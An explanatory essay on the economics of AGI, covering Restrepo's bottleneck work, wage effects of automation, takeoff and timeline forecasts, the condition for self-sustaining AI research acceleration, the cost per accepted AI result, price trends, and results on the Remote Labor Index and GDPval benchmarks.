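Only some unautomated tasks limit growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, separates "bottleneck" work from "supplementary" work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. This may include producing food and energy, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows. His examples include hospitality, literature, customer support and, he suspects, academic economics.

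Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, makes two large assumptions. The first is that some finite amount of computing can replicate every kind of work, with computer-controlled machines doing the physical part. The second is that the supply of computing grows without limit. From these he proves that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, though some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

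In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) propose a looser definition of AGI on this basis. AGI would exist once machines could do enough tasks for output to grow without limit, even if they could not do the rest. They give the example of athletes, whom no computer can replace because spectators care about human struggle. By this definition, a task that a system cannot do counts against it only if growth depends on that task, so "nearly all" valuable work could mean far fewer than all tasks.

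It is hard to know in advance which tasks those are. Thompson and colleagues note that people shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. A pharmacist's talk with a worried patient may look supplementary today but become a large part of what people want to buy in a much richer economy.

### Why the human wage is a moving target

Definitions such as the contest's compare the cost of a machine with the cost of a person, and both can change as automation spreads. If 80% of every job in the economy becomes free, and tasks are combined in fixed proportions, output rises fivefold. Because the machines are free, all of the income goes to people, and the pharmacist's pay rises from 60 to 300 dollars an hour at today's prices. A machine that does her whole job for 250 dollars an hour, which was far too expensive before, would now save the hospital money.

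At about 98.8% automation, an hour of her work would be worth 5,000 dollars. The expensive machine from the first section could then compete with her at the same price as before. Cheap but uneven AI can therefore make expensive AGI worth using sooner, because it raises the value of the remaining human work. Actual pay would rise less than this wherever many people could do the remaining tasks or machine work still cost something.

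The rise ends when machines can do the remaining tasks affordably. In Restrepo's model, the most that anyone can then earn is:

Highest wage = price of a unit of computing × units needed to replicate the work

If a computer can do an hour of a pharmacist's work for 20 dollars, nobody will pay a pharmacist more than that for the hour, even if the economy has grown a thousandfold. Restrepo finds that workers' share of national income falls towards zero, because the supply of computing keeps growing while the number of people does not.

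The cap need not be low at first, because computing is still scarce. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second, and he puts the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Together, those computers would have matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, or between one and ten on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's much higher estimate for the brain. The price of computing can also rise while it is this scarce. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the cost of renting an H100 chip rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

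Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing each requires and let computing power grow exponentially. Wages in their model depend on how much of the work requires a lot of computing. If every tenfold increase in computing let machines do half of the remaining work, there would always be plenty for people to do, and wages could rise forever, provided that investment in other equipment kept pace. If each increase automated 99% of the remaining work instead, people would compete for a rapidly shrinking set of tasks and wages would collapse.

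In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, the difficulty of tasks has an upper limit, so machines can eventually do all of them. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete (Korinek 2024, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*). The scenario's timeline of full automation within 20 years is an assumption rather than a finding, chosen to match the upper end of a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton.

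Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. He argues that competition cannot push workers' total pay below its old level, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and earn what they earned before. For example, suppose workers used to earn 60 dollars an hour and machines now do all work for 20. If labour were the only cost of production, goods would cost a third as much, so 20 dollars would buy what 60 used to. He admits that the argument weakens if workers in the zone need land or energy that is also in demand in the AGI economy.

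Much of the apparent conflict comes from different starting points. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computers, while in Korinek and Suh's baseline, wages collapse from the high level they reached under partial automation. Thompson and colleagues object that people today already live with partial automation, and that Restrepo's argument doesn't guarantee a gain from here. They seem right, since in Restrepo's own model, workers' pay can drop suddenly when a machine takes over their last remaining task.

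How abruptly this happens depends on whether computing or knowledge of how to automate tasks is scarce. Restrepo finds that if machines could already do every task but computing was expensive, which is close to a world of expensive superhuman AGI, automation would spread gradually and total wages would rise as it did. Wages in a given occupation would still fall for a while as machines took over its easier tasks. If computing was plentiful but nobody knew how to automate certain tasks, as with cheap but uneven AGI, each new discovery would cause sudden losses for some people, while others would enjoy high pay until their own tasks were automated. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two because tasks differ so much in what they require.

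### How fast an expensive machine becomes cheap

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing will become abundant on schedule. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that in many cases employing people would stay cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. In their figures, the performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Graphics chips, on which most AI runs, have kept improving for longer.

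Software has improved much faster. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, which is roughly a tripling every year. More efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold increase over the same period. The machine that costs 5,000 dollars an hour would take 53 years to match the pharmacist's 60 dollars if its cost fell by 8% a year, but about four years if its cost fell by two-thirds a year, the rate that corresponds to a yearly tripling.

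The 22,000-fold figure is for training models, and running costs may not fall at the same rate. Thompson and colleagues add that algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits. However, their example of a task that is hard for AI is now out of date. They noted that the best AI score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 was 16%, against 62% for people, but about a year later GPT-6 Astra did very well on the test's successor, ARC-AGI-3.

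### From the first automated tasks to superintelligence

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built an early formal model of how quickly AI might go from partial to full automation. His 2023 report measured "takeoff" as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. According to a summary in the LessWrong discussion of *The AI explosion might never happen*, his median was 2.9 years, with an 80% chance of between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The model included a feedback loop in which better software let the same chips do more research, which produced better software. The summary's writer expected a weaker loop and a slower takeoff.

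Davidson's two endpoints cover only cognitive tasks, so AI could complete his takeoff even if no robot could mix an infusion. The endpoints are also defined by what AI "could readily automate", which leaves open how long hospitals would take to use it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, divides the path into milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which could replace a leading AI company's programmers. The second, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is the group's version of AGI and is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, which is far beyond any expert, comes after that. None of these milestones requires robots or a price below human wages, so even superintelligence could cost more than human labor.

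In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also became about a year and a half earlier. One reason was faster growth in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because a new model had impressed him.

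The August update by Lifland and colleagues shortened the timelines slightly and added a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled their speed. He expected the gain over unaided work to double every five months and an Automated Coder to correspond to a 20-fold speed-up:

Gain now: 2 − 1 = 1

Gain needed: 20 − 1 = 19, or about 4.2 doublings

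4.2 × 5 months = 21 months

That gives May 2028, but the date depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 4% as roughly a lower bound, because METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found a speed-up of 4% to 20% in a trial that probably missed the keenest users. Starting from 4%, the same trend reaches a 20-fold speed-up around spring 2030.

A third method extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs to each method himself, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that suited their existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly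 90% to 80%. All of these forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines by late November 2026.

An Automated Coder does the work of one occupation, much like the third pharmacist machine. Wiblin points out that programming is only part of AI research and takes up less of researchers' time as AI does more of it. Messier parts of the job could take many years longer to automate. Lifland and colleagues have slowed the fastest takeoffs in their model because the model had left out the time needed to train new models with each improved algorithm.

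### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

A takeoff lasting months would require AI to improve AI research so much that progress kept accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and ask whether progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee this, because progress can still slow down if each new idea is much harder to find than the last.

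Their condition multiplies three quantities:

Return to research × research effort gained per unit of AI ability × AI ability gained from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources companies put into research had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points on this index, which makes the last quantity about 6.5 in their units. The middle quantity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point of AI ability must make research more than about 15% more productive.

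For the actual figure they made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. Growing fourfold over 16 points means about 9% a point, so the strength of the whole loop is:

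1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = about 0.6

Feedback of that strength would still turn a permanent 10% increase in research effort into a total increase of about 25%, because the resulting AI would add another 6%, then 3.6%, and so on. Each addition is smaller than the one before, so the total levels off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition using a number like the reproduction number in epidemiology, where effects grow only if the number is above 1. In its model, progress can also be rapid below that threshold, and a system can cross it before anyone sees progress speed up.

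The 9% estimate has errors in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and faster engineers do not speed up research held up by a lack of computers. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the value of each new point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on AI programming grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

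These results are compatible with Kokotajlo's forecast. If the index rises by 15 points a year, as Lifland and colleagues assume, his five-month doubling time implies that programmers become about 6% faster per point now and at most about 12% faster per point later. Both figures are below 15%, and programming is only part of research. An Automated Coder could therefore arrive in 2028 without self-sustaining acceleration before it. The pace of the later milestones would be in doubt.

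Bottlenecks can also stop an acceleration after it starts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that requires two processes, each using half of the computing. If AI eliminates the computing needed for one, the total falls by half and no further, as in the fixed-proportions economy. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI will help more with some parts of model-building than with others.

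An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and tuning its own algorithms, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly at work whose results are hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across the board. The resulting AI would be extremely capable in some fields, but hospitals, for example, would still need pharmacists.

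Money can strengthen the loop, since more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Restrepo leaves this out by letting computing grow at a rate fixed from outside his model. Even with all science automated, he gets fast but steady growth:

Growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + 1/β)

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and computing grows by 20% a year, output grows by 30% a year, which is the usual threshold for transformative growth. Restrepo concludes that growth explodes only if computing does. Thompson and colleagues reply that the supply of computing is exactly what a model of the transition needs to explain.

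### What separates months from decades

Forecasters who expect a gap of months differ from those who expect a gap of decades mainly in how much of the remaining work they think AI won't speed up. Suppose people alone would need 40 years of research to get from AI that does most cognitive work to AI that does nearly all of it. If AI makes half of that research instantaneous and doesn't speed up the rest, the gap is 20 years. If AI makes 90% of it instantaneous, the gap is four years, and at 99% it is about five months.

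Sarma and colleagues would revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. By the same arithmetic, with fixed proportions, automating half would only double the speed of research. If AI could use extra thinking to get by with fewer experiments, that would be a much stronger reason to revise those assumptions.

Experiments are the most obvious candidate for the slow part of AI research. About 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other preparatory work, and the rest went to the final training of models. A thousand brilliant AI researchers would soon be waiting for the same chips. But they might also design better experiments or learn more from small ones, which would make the shortage of chips matter less. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well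 research labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

Transformative AGI also requires automating physical work, much of which is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense. Someone can consistently expect an AI that outperforms every expert to arrive months after the Automated Coder, and machines that do nearly all paid work cheaply to arrive many years after that. This is one way to accept AI Futures' dates and still think transformative AGI by 2043 is unlikely.

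Companies could learn more about the research bottleneck with fairly little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI laboratories how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, and both. If twice the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, adding many machine researchers would probably achieve much less than forecasters with the shortest timelines assume.

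## What AI work costs compared with human wages

An employer who uses AI for a task pays for every attempt, including the failures, and usually pays a person to identify the failures. A model that is cheap to run therefore doesn't guarantee cheap work. The relevant comparison is between the total cost of an acceptable result and the wages of someone who could produce it.

### The cost of an accepted result

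Let a be the cost of one attempt, v the cost of checking it, and p the chance that it succeeds. An employer who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, just as someone who wants to roll a six needs six throws on average. So:

Expected cost per accepted result = (a + v) ÷ p

AI is the cheaper choice if this comes to less than the hourly wage multiplied by the hours a person would need.

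Take a report that a person could write in eight hours at 25 dollars an hour, for 200 dollars in all. One attempt by an AI costs 10 dollars, and somebody on the same wage needs two hours to check it:

If p = 0.5: (10 + 50) ÷ 0.5 = 120 dollars

If p = 0.25: (10 + 50) ÷ 0.25 = 240 dollars

The AI saves money at the first success rate and loses it at the second. The two options cost the same at p = 0.3.

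Most of the AI's cost in this example is checking, so cheaper computing saves relatively little. At p = 0.5, free computing would cut the cost only from 120 to 100 dollars, while halving the time for a check would cut it to 70. Signal65, an industry analyst firm, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on workplace jobs and put its cost at 2.46 dollars per correct task. It calculated that a business with 10,000 such jobs a month would still have about 140 failures to catch. If a worker on 25 dollars an hour spent six minutes checking each job, the checks would cost about as much as the AI.

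The formula assumes that the checker never makes mistakes. If the checker accepts one bad report in ten, then at p = 0.5, one in 11 accepted reports is wrong. If each of these costs 1,000 dollars to fix, the average cost of an accepted report rises from 120 dollars to 200, which eliminates the saving.

It also assumes that attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Suppose the AI always succeeds at half of the reports and never at the other half. Its average success rate is still 50%, but an employer who kept trying would spend money forever on reports the AI cannot write. If the employer gives a report to a person after one failed attempt, the average cost per report is 160 dollars. If the employer waits until three attempts have failed, the average is 220 dollars, which is more than paying people to write every report.

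### Why prices fall while bills rise

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. The cost of an attempt is the number of tokens the model reads and writes multiplied by their price, so a task can get cheaper even when the price per token rises. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives an example from the FrontierMath problems. In April 2025, the model o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about five million for the same score. The cost fell to about a third, which implies that the price per token nearly tripled.

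Most studies of falling AI prices track the cheapest model that reaches a chosen level of performance. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. It later called this finding less than ideal evidence because it left out how many tokens reasoning models use. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so they can cost more per question even when each token is cheap. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, this time measuring the cost of completing tasks with the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget at each date.

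Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also measured the cost of whole tests. They took prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive, multiplied them by the tokens each model used on three benchmarks, in science, mathematics and programming, and estimated how the cost of achieving the same score changed over time. Among models that offered the best value at the time, the cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

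They attribute a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to better hardware and stronger competition. To separate these effects, they studied models that anyone can download and run, since sellers of such models have little room for profit, and then adjusted for the fall in hardware prices.

Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The price of a given level of performance can still fall while this happens. Suppose last year's best model answered a set of questions for 100 dollars. This year a small model does equally well for 15 dollars, almost a sevenfold drop, while the new best model scores higher but costs 500 dollars, five times as much as last year's best.

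Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead measured how the price of a token at a given level of ability changed across the whole market, and found a much slower fall. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of ability that he estimated from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. An index that followed each model's own price would have fallen by only 7% a year, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They usually release a better one at a similar price, and such an index misses that improvement.

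The 40% figure is uncertain for reasons beyond that interval. Six of the benchmarks Zhu used showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data, and without them the fall is closer to 30% a year. Half of the total change came in two months of 2025, when companies released several strong, cheap models, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu also used list prices, which exclude discounts.

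An August version of the paper reported a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November revision because the data could not support it. His source had counted the tokens each model used per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and he had applied those counts to all earlier months, so his figures could not show whether a model had come to use fewer tokens over time. The figures also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold estimate.

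The price businesses pay for AI depends on which models they choose. Fortune (2026) reported that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from 1.15 dollars in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, based on figures from Ramp, a corporate spending company. Part of the fall probably came from businesses switching to cheaper models, because the leading models' share of use dropped from about 53% to 45% within weeks.

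| What the measure follows | Source | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to complete tasks at a fixed level of performance | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 13 times cheaper a year |
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score, best-value models | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper a year |
| Cost of running the leading models on a benchmark | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3 to 18 times more expensive a year |
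| List price per token at a fixed level of ability, whole market | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% cheaper a year |
| Price per token that American businesses paid | Ramp, in Fortune | March to September 2026 | 41% cheaper in six months |

For a comparison with wages, the cost of completed tasks is the best of these measures, since employers want finished work. But only buyers who keep switching to the best-value model get the fastest price drops. Total spending can also rise while every job gets cheaper, because people find more work for AI or give it longer jobs. IMD, a Swiss business school, gives the example of a unit of AI work that falls from one dollar to ten cents while a job that needed one unit comes to need 50, so the bill rises from one dollar to five. IMD also cites a study of programming tasks in which the same task used up to 30 times as many tokens on one run as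 on another, so a single trial is a poor guide to a task's cost.

### Two cases of very expensive work

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model attempted the first of Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, a set of visual puzzles. According to Gundlach and colleagues, OpenAI spent about 3,000 dollars per puzzle at the highest setting, enough to pay our 60-dollar-an-hour pharmacist for 50 hours. People can solve these puzzles without special training, so o3 was approaching human ability but cost far more than a person. If the cost of the same score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, it would be between 30 and 120 dollars per puzzle by December 2026. This is a projection, and the cost may have fallen much faster, as it did for the hardest science questions.

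Unsolved mathematics is a better example of expensive superhuman work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. Five models each tried every problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other models solved none.

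These two prices leave out Astra's 66 failures, which used up their budgets. The whole run cost roughly 20,000 dollars, or about 10,000 per solution. The formula gives nearly the same answer, with a at almost 300 dollars, p at 2 in 68 and v close to zero. The checking cost, v, is so low because the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step.

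Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it eventually solved five of the 68 problems. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved.

The results also show how badly the assumption of independent attempts can fail. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts at most of the remaining problems produced nothing. Overall, about 7% of these attempts succeeded. If every attempt had a 7% chance, the probability of six successes in six attempts at one problem would be less than one in a million. A mathematician can accept such uneven results because any solved problem is welcome and the others can wait, but a hospital can't leave most of its prescriptions unfilled.

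Proofs that a computer can check are cheap to verify but can be much more expensive to produce. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The computer-checkable version, written in Lean, ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a known result that the proof used. Some of Astra's failures may therefore have come from translating proofs into Lean rather than from the mathematics.

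It is hard to say whether 44,000 dollars is more than people would cost, because human mathematicians had failed at all of the problems and nobody has added up the hours they spent. The money would pay for a little over four months of work at 60 dollars an hour, and Bloom chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

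### Whether progress depends on spending more per task

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that time horizons might be growing partly because developers were spending more on each task. If the tasks an AI can do triple in length each year and its cost per task also triples, it stays equally competitive with people, who also cost more for longer tasks. If its cost grows faster, each new record is further from being economical. He compared such records to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical.

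Ord therefore calculated an hourly cost by dividing the cost of running a model on a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. He used a chart from METR that showed how the length of software tasks models could complete grew with spending. For people, the line was nearly straight, since eight hours of work costs about eight times as much as one. For the models, the curves rose and then flattened, so the last gains in task length were very expensive.

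| | Hourly cost at a cheap point on the curve | Hourly cost at the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.40 dollars | 13 dollars |
| GPT-5 | 13 dollars, for 45-minute tasks | 120 dollars, for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | 40 dollars | 350 dollars, for 90-minute tasks |
| Human software engineer | 120 dollars | 120 dollars |

The models fail half of the tasks at every point in the table, so an hour of successful work costs twice the listed amount, not counting the cost of checking it. For o3, that is 700 dollars instead of 350.

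Ord called his evidence moderate. The chart included few models, and METR had apparently based its cost estimates for OpenAI's models on the costs of an older one, so the true costs could be several times lower. But Gundlach and colleagues found some support for his argument in other data. When they held the cost of running the test constant, scores on the science benchmark improved only about half as fast. Higher spending explained much less of the progress in mathematics and programming.

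In February 2026, Epoch AI replied that Ord had compared only models that were the best available at release, which leaves out how quickly each ability then gets cheaper. It estimated that the cost of a given ability falls five to tenfold a year. If it first costs 50,000 dollars for an AI to copy a complicated web tool, it might cost 5,000 a year later and 500 a year after that. Costs fall because developers can train small models to imitate large ones, and because newer models need fewer steps to reach an answer. Epoch AI acknowledged that the decline may slow, since very small models may never be good at general work. Small models trained to imitate large ones are also more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

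They also disagree about reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries problems and developers reward its successes. Ord had argued elsewhere that it mainly teaches models to use longer answers well, so the buyer must pay for more tokens every time. He cited an OpenAI chart of scores on a mathematics exam. Letting the model think 100 times as much raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from more thinking would take about 10,000 times as much training. Epoch AI objected that the chart had few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that better methods had probably increased the gains from training since then.

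Ord and Epoch AI can both be right about prices, because Ord asks whether new abilities are affordable when they first appear and Epoch AI asks how long they stay expensive. If prices fell five- to tenfold a year, o3's hourly cost would drop from $350 to the engineer's $120 in about six to eight months. This delay could still grow, as Ord expected. If the launch price of the newest abilities tripled each year relative to wages, and prices fell tenfold a year after launch, each year's new abilities would take about six months longer to become affordable than the previous year's.

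Some newer models cost more than their predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost about 60% more than GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest setting, although it used fewer tokens. A delay of a year or two while prices fall would matter a lot for a forecast of 2028 but very little for one of 2043, unless prices start falling much more slowly.

### Chips and robots

Computing has recently become more expensive. As Wiblin reported, the rent for an H100 chip rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. Better software could more than offset this. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same work would have needed only about half as much computing after seven months, and would have cost about a fifth less despite the higher rent. But Zhu's index of list prices did not fall over those months, and more expensive chips are one possible reason.

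In November 2026, Epoch AI said that demand for chips still exceeded supply. It estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The two rates differ because memory and the connections between chips also affect how much work a chip can do. The rent for one older model of chip is therefore a limited guide to the cost of AI work.

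Physical work also requires a robot, whose hourly cost depends heavily on how many hours it is used. Suppose a robot costs 100,000 dollars and lasts five years. If a hospital uses it for 4,000 hours a year, it costs 5 dollars an hour, but if there is only enough suitable work for 800 hours, it costs 25 dollars an hour. A person paid 24 dollars an hour to supervise four such robots adds 6 dollars an hour to the cost of each, and repairs and electricity add more. These figures are invented, but they show why you can tell little about the hourly cost of Tesla's humanoid robot from the 20,000 dollar price the company once mentioned. The success rate also affects the cost, and a failed attempt at handling a glass vial can cost more than a failed attempt at writing a paragraph.

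### Measured prices and the 25-dollar threshold

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a machine equivalent to the human brain would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023. Ord calculated far lower hourly costs for AI models in 2025. Even o3's $350 is about 1/700 of the low end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range, and Grok 4's 40 cents is about 1/600,000 of it. Useful software work needs far less computing than they assigned to a brain, which supports the critics who thought their estimate was too high.

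Falling below 25 dollars an hour for successful work is harder. GPT-5 at 13 dollars seems to manage it easily, but it fails half the time, so successful work costs 26 dollars an hour before checks. Suppose an engineer on 120 dollars an hour spends ten minutes checking each 45-minute task. An attempt costs about 10 dollars and the check costs 20:

(10 + 20) ÷ 0.5 = 60 dollars per accepted result

This is cheaper than the 90 dollars the engineer would cost for 45 minutes of work, so a company could reasonably use GPT-5. But it is still 80 dollars per hour of human work, more than three times the threshold. Quicker checks or fewer failures would lower this cost more than a cheaper model would.

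Prices for the same work have probably fallen a long way since the 2025 models were released. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, even o3's $350 would drop to $25 within 14 to 20 months. But the threshold also has to cover a share of training costs and, for physical jobs, a robot. We also can't tell from list prices what the work costs the seller, because an AI company may sell at a loss to win customers or charge far more than its costs.

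The greatest limitation is that METR's tasks are self-contained software work, while the 25-dollar threshold applies to nearly all valuable work. Low success rates can keep the cost of other work high even when attempts are cheap. For example, the best success rate on real freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is 15.8%. If each attempt cost 10 dollars and each check cost 50, an accepted project would cost about 380 dollars. If no model can do a task, p is zero, and cheaper tokens can't make it affordable.

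## Tests on real work and the unevenness they show

Two tests built from professional work appeared in the autumn of 2025, and the same generation of AI did far better on one than on the other. On GDPval, from OpenAI, the best model matched or beat an experienced professional on almost half of the tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system did so on one project in 40. Scores on both have risen a lot since then, but they are still far apart.

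### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They bought most of these from experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who had already been paid to do the work. Each project includes a brief, its accompanying files and the professional's finished work. One project is a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another is a new arrangement of a song. The median project took 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

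Three evaluators compare each AI submission with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as doing the job at least as well. The majority decides, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but agreement was easy to reach because almost every submission failed. Two judges who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would also agree 94% of the time.

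The best system in 2025, an agent called Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly at the cheaper ones. Evaluators judged 46% of all AI submissions poor in quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% contained corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in sound editing, logos, report writing and charts made with code.

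In the public ranking for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of freelance projects by July 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, which covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

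Part of the improvement came from better working conditions. The first agents had one hour and up to 30 dollars per project, and little of the software a designer would use. The Center for AI Safety gave the 2026 models up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of 50 dollars, or 150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. But these changes can't explain all of the improvement, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%, and Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests.

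### Single pieces of office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product, describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Typical tasks are preparing a price quote for medical equipment or turning two investigators' notes into a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and usually produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

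For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared AI work with human work without being told which was which. Each comparison took them over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time, and GPT-5 did so about 39% of the time.

GPT-5's work was often usable even when it lost a comparison. A second group of experts reviewed a sample of these losses and most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases. They rated about 29% of the sample as unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If that sample was typical, GPT-5 made a catastrophic error on nearly one task in 50.

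Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time GPT-5 would save if an expert checked its work and redid whatever was not good enough. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per task and the expert 404, so it was 90 times as fast. But checking took 109 minutes, and the expert had to redo 61% of the tasks:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The expert therefore spends 11% less time. The saving would be larger if some of the weaker work were good enough to use or quick to repair, and smaller if the expert missed a serious mistake.

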